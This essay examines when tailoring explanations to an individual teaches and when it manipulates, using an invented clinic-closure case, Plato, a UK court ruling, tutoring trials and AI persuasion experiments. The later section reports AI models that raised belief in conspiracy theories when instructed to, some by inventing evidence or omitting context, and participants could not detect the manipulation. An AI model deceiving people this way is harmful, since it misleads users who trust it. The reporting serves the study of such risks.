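# Tailoring explanations to the individual: when it teaches and when it exploits

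## Explaining a decision to a particular person

Tailoring an explanation means changing it to fit what the speaker knows or guesses about one listener. Teachers do this when they pick an example from a pupil's hobby. A doctor describes the same operation one way to a colleague and another way to a frightened patient. Political campaigns do it too, sending one voter a message about taxes and the voter next door a message about crime. In each case, someone forms a picture of the listener and chooses facts, words and emphasis to suit it. Most people welcome this from the teacher but are at least uneasy about it from the campaign. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what accounts for the difference.

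The explainer is the person, institution or AI system that gives the account of a decision, and the listener is the person who receives it. A profile is the set of facts about the listener that the explainer has stored or inferred. The generic version of an explanation is the one the explainer would give to anyone, without using a profile. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026), a proposal for AI-generated explanations, calls for a profile in the form of an "audience model" of who the listeners are and what they already know, which the system can revise during the conversation. It also lists rhetorical strategies among the things a communicator should settle in advance, so the same design includes tools for teaching and tools for persuading.

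Microtargeting means sending different persuasive messages to small groups or single people according to their profiles. It is called psychological targeting when the profiles consist of personality or other psychological traits. A message's persuasive effect is how far it moves opinions or choices toward the explainer's position, compared with a control group. Experiments are needed to find out how much tailoring adds to this effect.

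Framing means presenting the same facts differently. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example and also warns that merely selecting which true information to present might be manipulative. Manipulation is, roughly, influence by means other than force or fairly offered reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of a listener's weakness or weaker position.

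### The clinic and the three residents

In an invented case, a city follows the advice of an AI planning system and replaces a small neighbourhood clinic with a hospital across town. Expected deaths fall from 12 to 9 per 1,000 emergency patients, and the 9 includes any deaths the longer journey causes. Travel time rises from 10 to 25 minutes, and the city saves money.

This example assumes that everyone knows the city's real reasons. It wanted fewer deaths and lower costs, and it accepted a longer journey in return. Determining whether an AI system's stated reasons are the ones that drove its advice is a hard but separate problem, because even an explainer who knows the real reasons has to decide what to tell each person.

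The city could describe even these few numbers in several ways that are all true but sound different. It could report three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, a quarter fewer deaths, or a rise in survival from 98.8% to 99.1%. It could say that the journey gets 15 minutes longer or that it gets two and a half times as long.

Three residents ask why the clinic is closing. One is a retired nurse who reads statistics and will want to know where the 12 and the 9 came from. Another is a man who prizes loyalty to the neighbourhood. The third is a recently bereaved woman who fears losses and for whom the word "deaths" is emotionally charged. The city could send all three a generic letter with both pairs of figures and the saving. It could also, without saying anything false, send the nurse its method, tell the man that the hospital will look after his neighbours, and talk to the woman only about the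 lives that would have been lost if the clinic had stayed open.

### Understanding, contesting and accepting

Whether the three messages are any good depends on what the city is trying to bring about.

It may want the residents to understand the decision. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding some matter, in a given context and with a given explainability goal. Because the definition includes the listener, some tailoring is part of explaining. A table of confidence intervals, for example, may explain something to the nurse but nothing to a neighbour who has never seen one.

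Explanations also differ in what they help people understand. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on the design and regulation of AI and separated descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, from normative ones, which cover the reasons and norms behind its decisions and use. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) similarly distinguishes explaining how a decision arose from justifying it. For example, "The planning system ranked the hospital first" describes how a decision arose, while "Three fewer people in every thousand will die" is an attempt to justify it. A resident could know either of these without knowing the other.

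A second possible goal is to let the residents contest the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. Their examples are automated decisions about individuals, such as job applicants, whereas the clinic is a single decision about a whole neighbourhood, but the test carries over easily. To contest the closure, the residents would need to know three things that are missing from the generic letter: whether the 1,000 patients are typical of the city or of their own streets, how people with cardiac arrests fare after 25 minutes on the road, and whether the planners ever compared the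 hospital with a better-equipped clinic.

A person can understand a decision and still be unable to contest it. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a job applicant rejected by a hiring model. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that flips the result. He would also have got it if he were white. Both statements are counterfactual explanations, which describe how the output would differ if some input were different. The missing year may well be the better answer to "why?", but Kenji needs the fact about race in order to object. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, had argued that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding. Huang and Grote seem right to reply that this is not enough for someone who wants to contest a decision, since the primary reason for a rejection can be innocent even when another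 true fact about it gives grounds to object.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels at which a person can contest a decision, and finds that the usual explanations of a model support only the lowest two. A person can use them to show, for instance, that the system gets a similar case wrong, but not that it got their own case wrong.

Finally, the city may want the residents to accept the decision, meaning that they agree with it or at least stop objecting. This aim is newer than the others. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed three aims for explaining an automated decision to the person it affects: to help them understand it, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what would have to change for a better result next time. (The third has little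 use here, since residents can't bring back a clinic by changing their own circumstances, such as their income.) Wachter and colleagues also hoped that explanations would build trust and so make society more accepting of algorithms, but they saw this as a by-product. In research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, acceptance is an aim in its own right. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes persuasion as an explicit design goal in that field and tries to use it to steer people toward greener options.

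It can be legitimate to want people to accept a decision. One expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed said that people should be able to recognise an acceptable decision, so that they don't file appeals merely to delay something inconvenient. If the hospital really is the better choice, a resident who understands the reasons will often come to accept it. But people can also accept a decision without understanding the reasons. The bereaved woman might drop her objection because the letter frightened her, and a survey that measured only support for the plan would count her the same as a neighbour who had checked the figures.

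### Plato on souls and flattery

Plato saw most of this problem in the fourth century BC, and he came at it from both sides.

In the *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates imagines a man who calls himself a physician because he knows which drugs warm the body, which cool it and which cause vomiting, but who has no idea whom to give them to, when, or how much. Phaedrus says that real doctors would think him crazy. Socrates compares him to a speaker who has memorised the devices of rhetoric without studying his hearers. A true artist, he says, will classify the kinds of soul and the kinds of speech, match them, and know why a given speech persuades one sort of person and not another. He will give elaborate discourses to complex souls and simple talks to simple ones. Socrates faults writing by this standard because a written text, like a generic explanation, gives every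 reader the same answer and cannot choose whom to address.

Plato therefore treats tailoring as the mark of competence, but he attaches conditions. The speaker must know the truth about his subject, and Socrates rejects the view of Tisias, a teacher of rhetoric, that only plausibility counts in court. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates also disparages recitations that sway people with no chance for questioning and teaching. Matching speech to soul guarantees neither condition. Socrates himself says this art serves "either for purposes of instruction or of persuasion".

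The *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925) is much harsher on rhetoric. Socrates argues that doctors investigate the nature of the person they treat and can explain what they do, while cooks pursue pleasure without investigating anything. He classes rhetoric with cookery as a branch of flattery, which aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. He says a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook before a jury of children over who understands food.

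Gorgias, the orator of the title, has already offered a rather good defence of oratory. He used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and when a patient refused medicine or surgery and the doctor could not persuade them, Gorgias did. Presumably some of those patients lived because of it. Socrates distinguishes persuasion that yields knowledge from persuasion that yields belief without knowledge, and gets Gorgias to agree that orators produce the second kind, so such a patient would end up with only belief. Socrates adds that an orator could not teach a large crowd such weighty matters in a short time. That excuse is weaker for an AI system that can talk to each resident separately, for as long as the resident likes.

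The flatterer in the *Gorgias* is like an ignorant cook who has studied nobody, while the good speaker in the *Phaedrus* knows both the truth and his listeners. Neither description fits a speaker who knows the truth and has studied the listener closely, but still only wants to win. Plato was aware of this danger, since Socrates remarks in the *Phaedrus* that whoever knows the truth is also best at finding things that resemble it. A campaign with good profiles comes close to being such a speaker, so knowledge of the listener is no longer enough to distinguish a good speaker from a flatterer.

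### When the explainer holds power

Unlike a customer who can leave a shop if they distrust the salesman's pitch, the three residents can't leave the city's emergency system without moving house. The city also wrote the explanation for its own decision.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Vredenburgh bases her argument on this kind of dependence. She argues that people who live under hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and hold someone to account for mistakes. Her example is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model for evaluating teachers as an input to firing decisions. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody able to tell them why. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanation. Karlan and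 Kugelberg disagree. According to MINT Research's summary of their 2025 paper, they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The clinic case does not depend on who is right, because even if the city owes the residents no explanation, they will rely on any explanation it gives them when they decide whether to object.

The goal of acceptance can conflict with the others here. Huang and Grote note that contesting a decision is adversarial, and that an institution may prefer that people not discover its errors. Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, add that a decision-maker could in theory shape an explanation's content and delivery so that fewer people contest.

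The London borough of Haringey did something close to this in a public consultation. For the year starting in April 2013, central government cut its funding to local authorities for council tax relief, a discount for poorer households, to 90% of the previous year's sum. In August 2012 Haringey published a draft scheme that passed the shortfall on to claimants, cutting relief by 18% to 22% for everyone on it below pension age. The consultation document explained the funding cut and asked how to share out the reduction, but it did not mention that the council could instead raise council tax, trim other services or draw on its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses mentioned another way of meeting the shortfall. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful.

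The 20 responses don't prove that the omission silenced people, because no comparable group of residents saw a fuller document. The legal reasoning doesn't depend on whether it did. In the Legal Action Group's extracts from *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*, Lord Reed wrote that the document "disguised the choice made by Haringey itself". The authority must tell residents enough about the realistic alternatives, and about the reasons for its preference, for them to respond intelligently. The ruling concerns a statutory duty to consult before a decision, so it would not automatically cover a letter that a city sends afterwards. But it does identify the harm, which is that people cannot object to a choice if they don't know that anyone made one.

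Haringey did this with the same document for every household. With tailoring, it could have given each household a different reason not to object, and neighbours would have had no common text to compare. The judgment does allow for adaptation, though. Lord Wilson observed that how specific a consultation must be may depend on who is being consulted, and that members of the public, perhaps especially the economically disadvantaged, may need more detail than another local authority would. By that standard, the city could send the nurse and the bereaved woman quite different letters about the clinic, as long as both letters included what else it could have done.

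## Adapting to what a person knows and believes

If the city sends the retired nurse its methods and her neighbour a plain summary, it is adapting to what each already knows. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well this works in teaching. Adapting to what someone believes is more sensitive, because the explainer often hopes to change the belief.

### How a tutor adapts

Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. His tutor first finds out how he got that answer, perhaps by setting a second problem, and sees that he adds the tops and then the bottoms. She then chooses a task slightly beyond what he can do alone, say 1/2 plus 1/4, and gives him a drawing of a cake cut into quarters to help. Next she sets a similar problem to check whether he has understood. If he has, she takes the drawing away, and later she stops giving hints.

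The drawing and the hints are scaffolding, temporary support that lets a learner do what he can't yet do alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range of tasks a learner can manage with help but not alone. Easier tasks teach him little, and harder ones leave him lost even with good help.

Intelligent tutoring systems are programs that automate much of this routine. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, explained that such a system compares each step a student takes with a list of possible steps, including common mistakes, so that it can offer a hint. It also uses the exercises to estimate what the student can do, and picks the next task accordingly. Experts have to list the steps in advance, which limits what these systems can teach. A system could check whether an essay on why the sky is blue covered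 the right physics, but it could help only with the mechanics of writing in an essay on why the blues are popular, because nobody can anticipate all the steps that argument might take.

In the same talk, VanLehn presented results from his 2011 review, which compared four kinds of tutoring with no tutoring. The gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.8 would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 79th percentile.

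| Kind of tutoring | What the tutor responds to | Comparisons | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | The final answer | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based software | Each step of the work | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based software | The reasoning behind each step | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutors | Whatever the student says or does | 10 | 0.79 |

Many people had expected human tutors to do much better than this, partly because in 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom had put the gain from one-to-one tutoring at two standard deviations. The low figure for substep-based software probably reflects which studies measured it, since in 11 direct comparisons it outperformed step-based software by 0.16 standard deviations. VanLehn proposed that the gains level off once a tutor responds to each step. His review predates chatbots, but it suggests that much of a tutor's benefit comes from noticing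 where in the work a student went wrong.

### Estimating what a learner knows

A tutor has to infer what a pupil knows from his answers, and some of those will be lucky guesses. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, is about the simplest model for doing this. It assumes that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and it tracks a single number, the probability p that she does. A learner who knows the skill still gets a problem wrong with probability s, the slip rate. One who doesn't know it gets a problem right with probability g, the guess rate. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives the standard formulas for updating p:

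After a correct answer: new p = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After a wrong answer: new p = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

A person can get a problem right by knowing the skill and not slipping, or by guessing without knowing it. The first formula gives the share of correct answers that come from knowing the skill, and the second gives the share of wrong answers that come from knowing it but slipping.

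Suppose a learner has a 0.4 chance of knowing the skill, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. The chance that she knows it and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that she doesn't know it and guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A correct answer therefore raises the estimated chance that she knows the skill to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08.

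She may also learn something from working on the problem. To account for this, the model adds t(1 − p) to the new estimate, where t is the chance that someone who didn't know the skill picks it up from one problem. If t is 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.775. A second correct answer would take it to about 0.95 and a third to about 0.99. A tutoring program would move on to the next skill somewhere around there.

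This is a very simplified picture of a person. It cannot represent partial understanding, and as *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes, it assumes that a student is equally likely to answer any problem testing the same skill correctly. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argued that it would fail completely in a beginners' programming course. Beginners rarely write correct code at the first attempt, often because of a misplaced symbol, so the estimate would never reach mastery however much they learned.

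Chung and colleagues built a richer model that measured mastery continuously and separately estimated where each student started, how fast she learned and how far she could get. It drew on how students edited their code and whether they asked the course chatbot for explanations or just for answers. The program then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem in the most promising sequence.

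A five-month trial tested this on 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same course material and chatbot, but half got problems in an order the program chose for them, and half got a fixed order from easy to hard. On a written exam without any devices, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. This is an unusually clean test of adapting to knowledge, because so little else differed between the groups. The gain was confined to beginners, who scored 0.215 standard deviations higher, while students who already knew some Python gained practically nothing (0.008). Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent more time and made more attempts. That extra effort may explain the gain, but the researchers can't be sure because they randomised only the order of the problems.

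### Expertise and learning styles

Instruction that helps a beginner can hinder someone who knows the subject, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects*, a tutorial for medical educators, gives the example of explanatory text next to an animation, which helped novices while experts did better without it. This is probably because novices need unfamiliar material organised for them, while experts have to read through things they already know.

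Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with little support, by about 0.43. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites an exception, a study of mathematical argument in which worked examples were particularly effective for the more knowledgeable students. Knowledge is a matter of degree, so a teacher has to judge how much support a given class needs. But the average pattern is clear enough to justify giving the nurse a different letter.

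The evidence for sorting people by how they like to learn is much weaker. According to the theory of learning styles, "visual" learners should get pictures and "auditory" learners should get speech. Sorting only makes sense if each group does better with its own kind of material. If everyone does better with pictures, a teacher can give everyone pictures without sorting them.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching teaching to learning style helped by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. However, matching helped at least two of the groups, as the theory requires, on only 26% of the learning measures, and only five of the studies met their quality standards. An earlier review, *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, had found no overall improvement. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger concluded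 that the benefits are too small and too infrequent to justify wide use. They also warned that a student told she has a particular style may come to believe she can learn only that way, and so never develop her other skills.

A trait is worth recording in a profile only if it affects which explanation a person understands. Prior knowledge is worth recording because people who know little about a subject need the opposite kind of explanation from people who know a lot. A trait that people recognise in themselves and readily report in a questionnaire may make no difference to which explanation they understand.

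### When AI helps too much

Most trials of AI tutors change many things at once, so they are better evidence about AI help in general than about tailoring. Several recent results are good. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask Socratic questions and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would start a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when comparing classes and 0.32 when comparing students. Student satisfaction did not detectably change.

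AI tutors also compare well with human ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) found that pupils at five British schools did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human one, though human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before it was sent. *StudentBench* (2026) measured the progress of 2,383 people on questions from the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test, and found AI tutoring statistically equivalent to expert human tutoring. One of the AI tutors cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human.

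Other experiments show that help can backfire. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could give them the answer if they typed "answer?", and they solved more problems than the control group while they had it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

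Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants could get past this filter by using the AI. A second experiment with 585 people fixed the flaw, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. Participants who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers solved 65%, while those who said they had used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Because people chose how to use the AI, this doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores, although the groups had scored about the same on an earlier test.

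Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found something similar in a trial where AI helped overall. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students with access to ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, although that result is statistically weaker. Of those who used AI, 9% had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but this advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without AI.

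Experiments that randomly assign how learners use the same AI tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, and in four, steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised their later test scores. One of the four took place in Turkish high schools, where Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary access to GPT-4 with a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Ordinary access improved pupils' work during practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without AI, and the hints removed much or all of this harm. In the other two experiments, a specially designed tutor did no better than plain ChatGPT, and written guidance on how to use AI didn't raise exam scores.

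An AI that hands over each answer responds precisely to what the person asked for, but it skips the last step of the tutor's routine, which is taking the help away. Students can't easily notice this themselves. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students without access to AI thought it would have raised their score on the second test by about 25 percentage points, when the real effect was about 4.

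### Answering a person's own reasons

The pupil who got 2/5 isn't particularly attached to his answer, but someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax may have thought so for years and can usually say why. Researchers had often assumed that a short conversation full of counterevidence would do little to change such a person's mind.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand published experiments in 2024 that challenged this view. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. An AI model condensed this into a short statement, and the participants rated how sure they were of it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with the AI, which was instructed to argue against the theory, and rated their belief again. Belief fell by about 20% on average. The tailoring relied mainly on reasons the participants had just typed in, so nobody had to guess at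 their psychology.

In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one ingredient of the conversation at a time to try to find out which ones lowered belief. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6, a drop of 10.9 points. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, the drop was only 3.8 points. No other change made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 11.6 points when they told the AI to inform rather than persuade, and by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the plausible range is 58% to 101%.

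These experiments could detect only fairly large differences, so rapport or length may still have contributed a little. Most participants also kept believing. In the first experiment, 16.5% of those who leaned towards the theory before the standard conversation leaned against it afterwards.

A more important gap for anyone interested in tailoring is that Costello and colleagues never tested a message that had equally good facts but ignored the person's own reasons. Even the single message answered what each participant had written. Their results make a strong case that the AI needed facts, but it is unclear how much it mattered that those facts addressed each person's reasons.

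The same kind of conversation can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a theory and told the AI to argue either for or against it. They first used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. Belief rose 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against it. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards had similar effects in both directions.

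Participants could not reliably tell that the AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, although ratings across all four experiments slightly favoured the AI that argued against it. People may well have felt that the AI was taking them seriously, since it was answering their own half-formed suspicions.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Conversations promoting a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while those against it still lowered belief by about 11. In roughly 15% of the conversations that were supposed to promote a theory, the AI didn't argue for it, and often argued against it. In most of the others it still raised belief somewhat, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the last experiment, three of the leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6,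 Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show that answering someone's own reasons doesn't protect them from being misled, and that the outcome depends on how a company builds and instructs its AI.

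### What separates teaching from winning agreement

In the best tutoring trials, researchers took the AI away and then tested the students. The conspiracy experiments instead measured how sure people were of a statement. It's good if people become less sure of something false, but that doesn't show that they will judge the next theory any better. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people's belief in other conspiracy theories also rose or fell, depending on which side the AI had taken. This looks more like a change in general outlook than a new skill.

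One mark of teaching is that the teacher measures success by what the learner can do alone. A chatbot that solves all of a student's homework fails this test, even though it may be honest with her. But the test doesn't rule out indoctrination, since a sect can train its members to recite and defend its doctrine without help.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler adds a second condition in *Reason and Teaching* (1973). He argues that to teach people, in the usual sense, is to give them reasons and let them judge those reasons for themselves. A teacher wants her pupils to hold true beliefs and to be able to say what supports those beliefs. She therefore has to let them ask for a better reason or point out a flaw in the one she gave, which the sect's trainer doesn't allow.

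The AI that argued against conspiracy theories does fairly well by Scheffler's standard. It gave people evidence that bore on their own reasons, and it still worked when they knew what it was trying to do. A belief that rests on good reasons should also survive a fuller account of the evidence, and people's new doubts did. In the last experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, belief in the theory stayed down after a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims. When the first conversation had promoted the theory, the correction brought belief down again, and in the earlier experiments belief ended up lower than at the start. The comparison isn't perfect, because the corrections also came from an AI, and people who have just learned that an AI misled them may overreact.

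A sceptic could object that real teachers don't live up to any of this. They tell 14-year-olds that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, which is false. They can't give a five-year-old reasons for everything. They also want their pupils to agree with them, and mark down those who don't.

The point about simplification has some force, but Scheffler's condition only requires a teacher to submit to her pupils' judgement at some points, not in every sentence. The planetary model of the atom helps pupils with their first problems, a later course replaces it, and a pupil who asks awkward questions can get a better answer straight away. A simplification becomes suspect when the explainer picks it because the full story would give the listener grounds to object. The city can reasonably tell the nurse's neighbour that the hospital will mean three fewer deaths per thousand patients without explaining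 the statistical methods, but it can't leave out the longer journey for the sake of simplicity. It also has less licence to simplify than a school does, because its letter may be the only explanation the residents ever get.

A geometry teacher hopes her pupils will agree that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but a pupil who accepts this on her word and can't follow the proof hasn't learned what she was trying to teach. The difference between understanding and agreement is easier to see when a pupil understands and still disagrees. A biology teacher can give full marks to someone who explains natural selection accurately but doesn't believe it. A city that wants only to stop its residents from objecting has to count it as a failure when they understand its explanation and still disagree.

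## Adapting to what a person values

The resident who values loyalty to his neighbourhood may understand the city's figures and still object. He believes a community should look after its own, and a letter about death rates has no obvious connection to that belief. To reach him, the city can start from his loyalty instead.

It would first find out or guess what he values. It would then look for a reason that connects the closure to that value and put that reason at the top of his letter, before anything it also tells other people.

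Suppose the city writes that three more of his neighbours will survive for every thousand who need emergency care. Saving lives really was one of the city's reasons, so the city has only described that reason in terms he cares about. But the new wording also implies that the figure applies to his neighbourhood, when it may only describe the city as a whole. The city would have to check this before writing about his neighbours.

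Suppose the clinic's nurses are all moving to the hospital, where they will keep working as a team. The city could lead with that, and a loyal man would probably be glad to hear it. But the planners learned about the nurses only after choosing the hospital, and would have chosen it anyway. If he later hears that half the nurses have resigned, he will reasonably think the case for the closure has weakened. He may write to the city to say so, but the officials will see no reason to reconsider. He will have argued over a reason that played no part in the decision, when he could have been asking about cardiac arrests and the 25-minute journey.

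The city can still mention the nurses. It only has to add that they played no part in the decision.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the moral values of people who would normally oppose it. Much of the research on it goes back to the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer. In 2013 they found that American conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after reading about pollution as something impure and contaminating. They drew on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to a handful of basic concerns. In surveys, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, while conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and purity.

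Feinberg and Willer published a larger set of experiments in 2015, in which they first tested whether people reframe without prompting. They asked liberals to write a few sentences that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and told them that persuasive writers could win $50. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives stress more, while 34% contradicted one. When conservatives had to persuade liberals to make English the official language of the United States, only 8% appealed to liberal values. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that moral reframing isn't intuitive, and that people tend to use the moral arguments they themselves believe.

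The researchers then wrote the reframed arguments themselves. In one experiment, 261 people read either an argument that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans, an argument that all citizens deserve equal treatment, or, as a control, an article about the history of skiing. Among the more conservative participants, support for same-sex marriage was about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale after the patriotic argument than after the equality argument, and about 0.5 points higher than after the skiing article. The second comparison suggests that the patriotic argument raised support, not just that the equality argument lowered it. But that estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to a full point. And since the control group read no argument for same-sex marriage, the experiment can't show whether the patriotic argument works better than one with no moral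 slant.

Others have since had success with the technique. In two experiments with 4,138 people, reported in *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022), a left-wing presidential candidate gained support by presenting his economic programme in terms of values such as patriotism. The technique also works for attacks on a candidate. In *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2017), conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading a criticism based on loyalty than after reading one based on fairness.

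But the evidence for matching messages to people's values is mixed. In *Green and good?*, Troy, Eng and Skurka (2024) gave 715 American adults climate messages with five different moral slants and found no benefit from matching the slant to the reader's values. However, a mismatched slant did make readers think the message was less effective. Instructing AI systems to use moral reframing has also worked poorly in persuasion trials.

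### What 702 experiments found

Messages can also match motives other than moral values. An advertisement for volunteering can offer career-minded people useful contacts and more altruistic people a chance to help others. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 702 experiments on messages matched to people's goals, needs and values, with 206,482 participants and 5,251 estimates of the effect of matching.

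Matched messages were more persuasive on average than comparison messages, with an effect of r = 0.20 (plausible range 0.18 to 0.22), where 0 would mean matching made no difference. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 66th percentile. Earlier reviews of other kinds of matching, such as matching by age, had mostly found average effects below 0.10.

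The narrow range around 0.20 is for the average effect, and individual results varied far more. Effects above 0.40 were fairly common, and so were negative ones, where the matched message did worse. Most of the 702 experiments used student samples (64%), and most recruited in North America (430).

The more serious problem for anyone considering tailored letters is that matching worked best in three circumstances: when researchers matched the message to people's situation instead of to lasting differences between them, when they created the motive in the experiment instead of measuring an existing one, and when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives. None of these applies to the city, which wants to match a lasting value it can't create and would otherwise send a generic letter that doesn't conflict with anyone's motives. It should probably expect an effect smaller than 0.20.

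### The cost of a mismatch

If a matched message is more persuasive than a mismatched one, either the match helped or the mismatch hurt. Most experiments can't show which because they don't include a neutral message. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments that included one.

In the first, 689 people read about a chance to volunteer at a recycling plant. Every version mentioned drawbacks. In the neutral version these were general, such as that most days would be less pleasant than the tour. In the other versions, the drawbacks related to a particular motive. For the desire to learn, for example, the drawback was that the supervisor could give volunteers wrong information. On a seven-point scale, willingness to volunteer averaged 4.9 after the neutral version, 4.0 when the drawback touched one of a person's lesser motives,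 and 3.5 when it touched one of their main ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested both matched and mismatched messages by showing 1,101 Americans one of three advertisements for an invented crime-reduction charity. The liberal version promised education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promised neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral version promised meetings with community leaders. The researchers estimated that, for a moderately liberal person, seeing the conservative advertisement instead of the neutral one lowered opinion of the charity by 1.05 standard deviations, while seeing the liberal one raised it by only 0.07. Only people with strong political views clearly preferred a matched advertisement to the neutral one, but a mismatched advertisement did harm even among people with a slight political leaning. Mismatched advertisements also made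 people more willing to work against the charity, for instance by discouraging a friend from volunteering.

These losses are very large, and an appeal to moral values would probably cause smaller ones. The advertisements openly described the charity's goals as liberal or conservative, which sets one political camp against the other. Values divide people less sharply. As Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out, conservatives care about fairness too, so an argument from fairness may not persuade a conservative, but it need not conflict with his beliefs.

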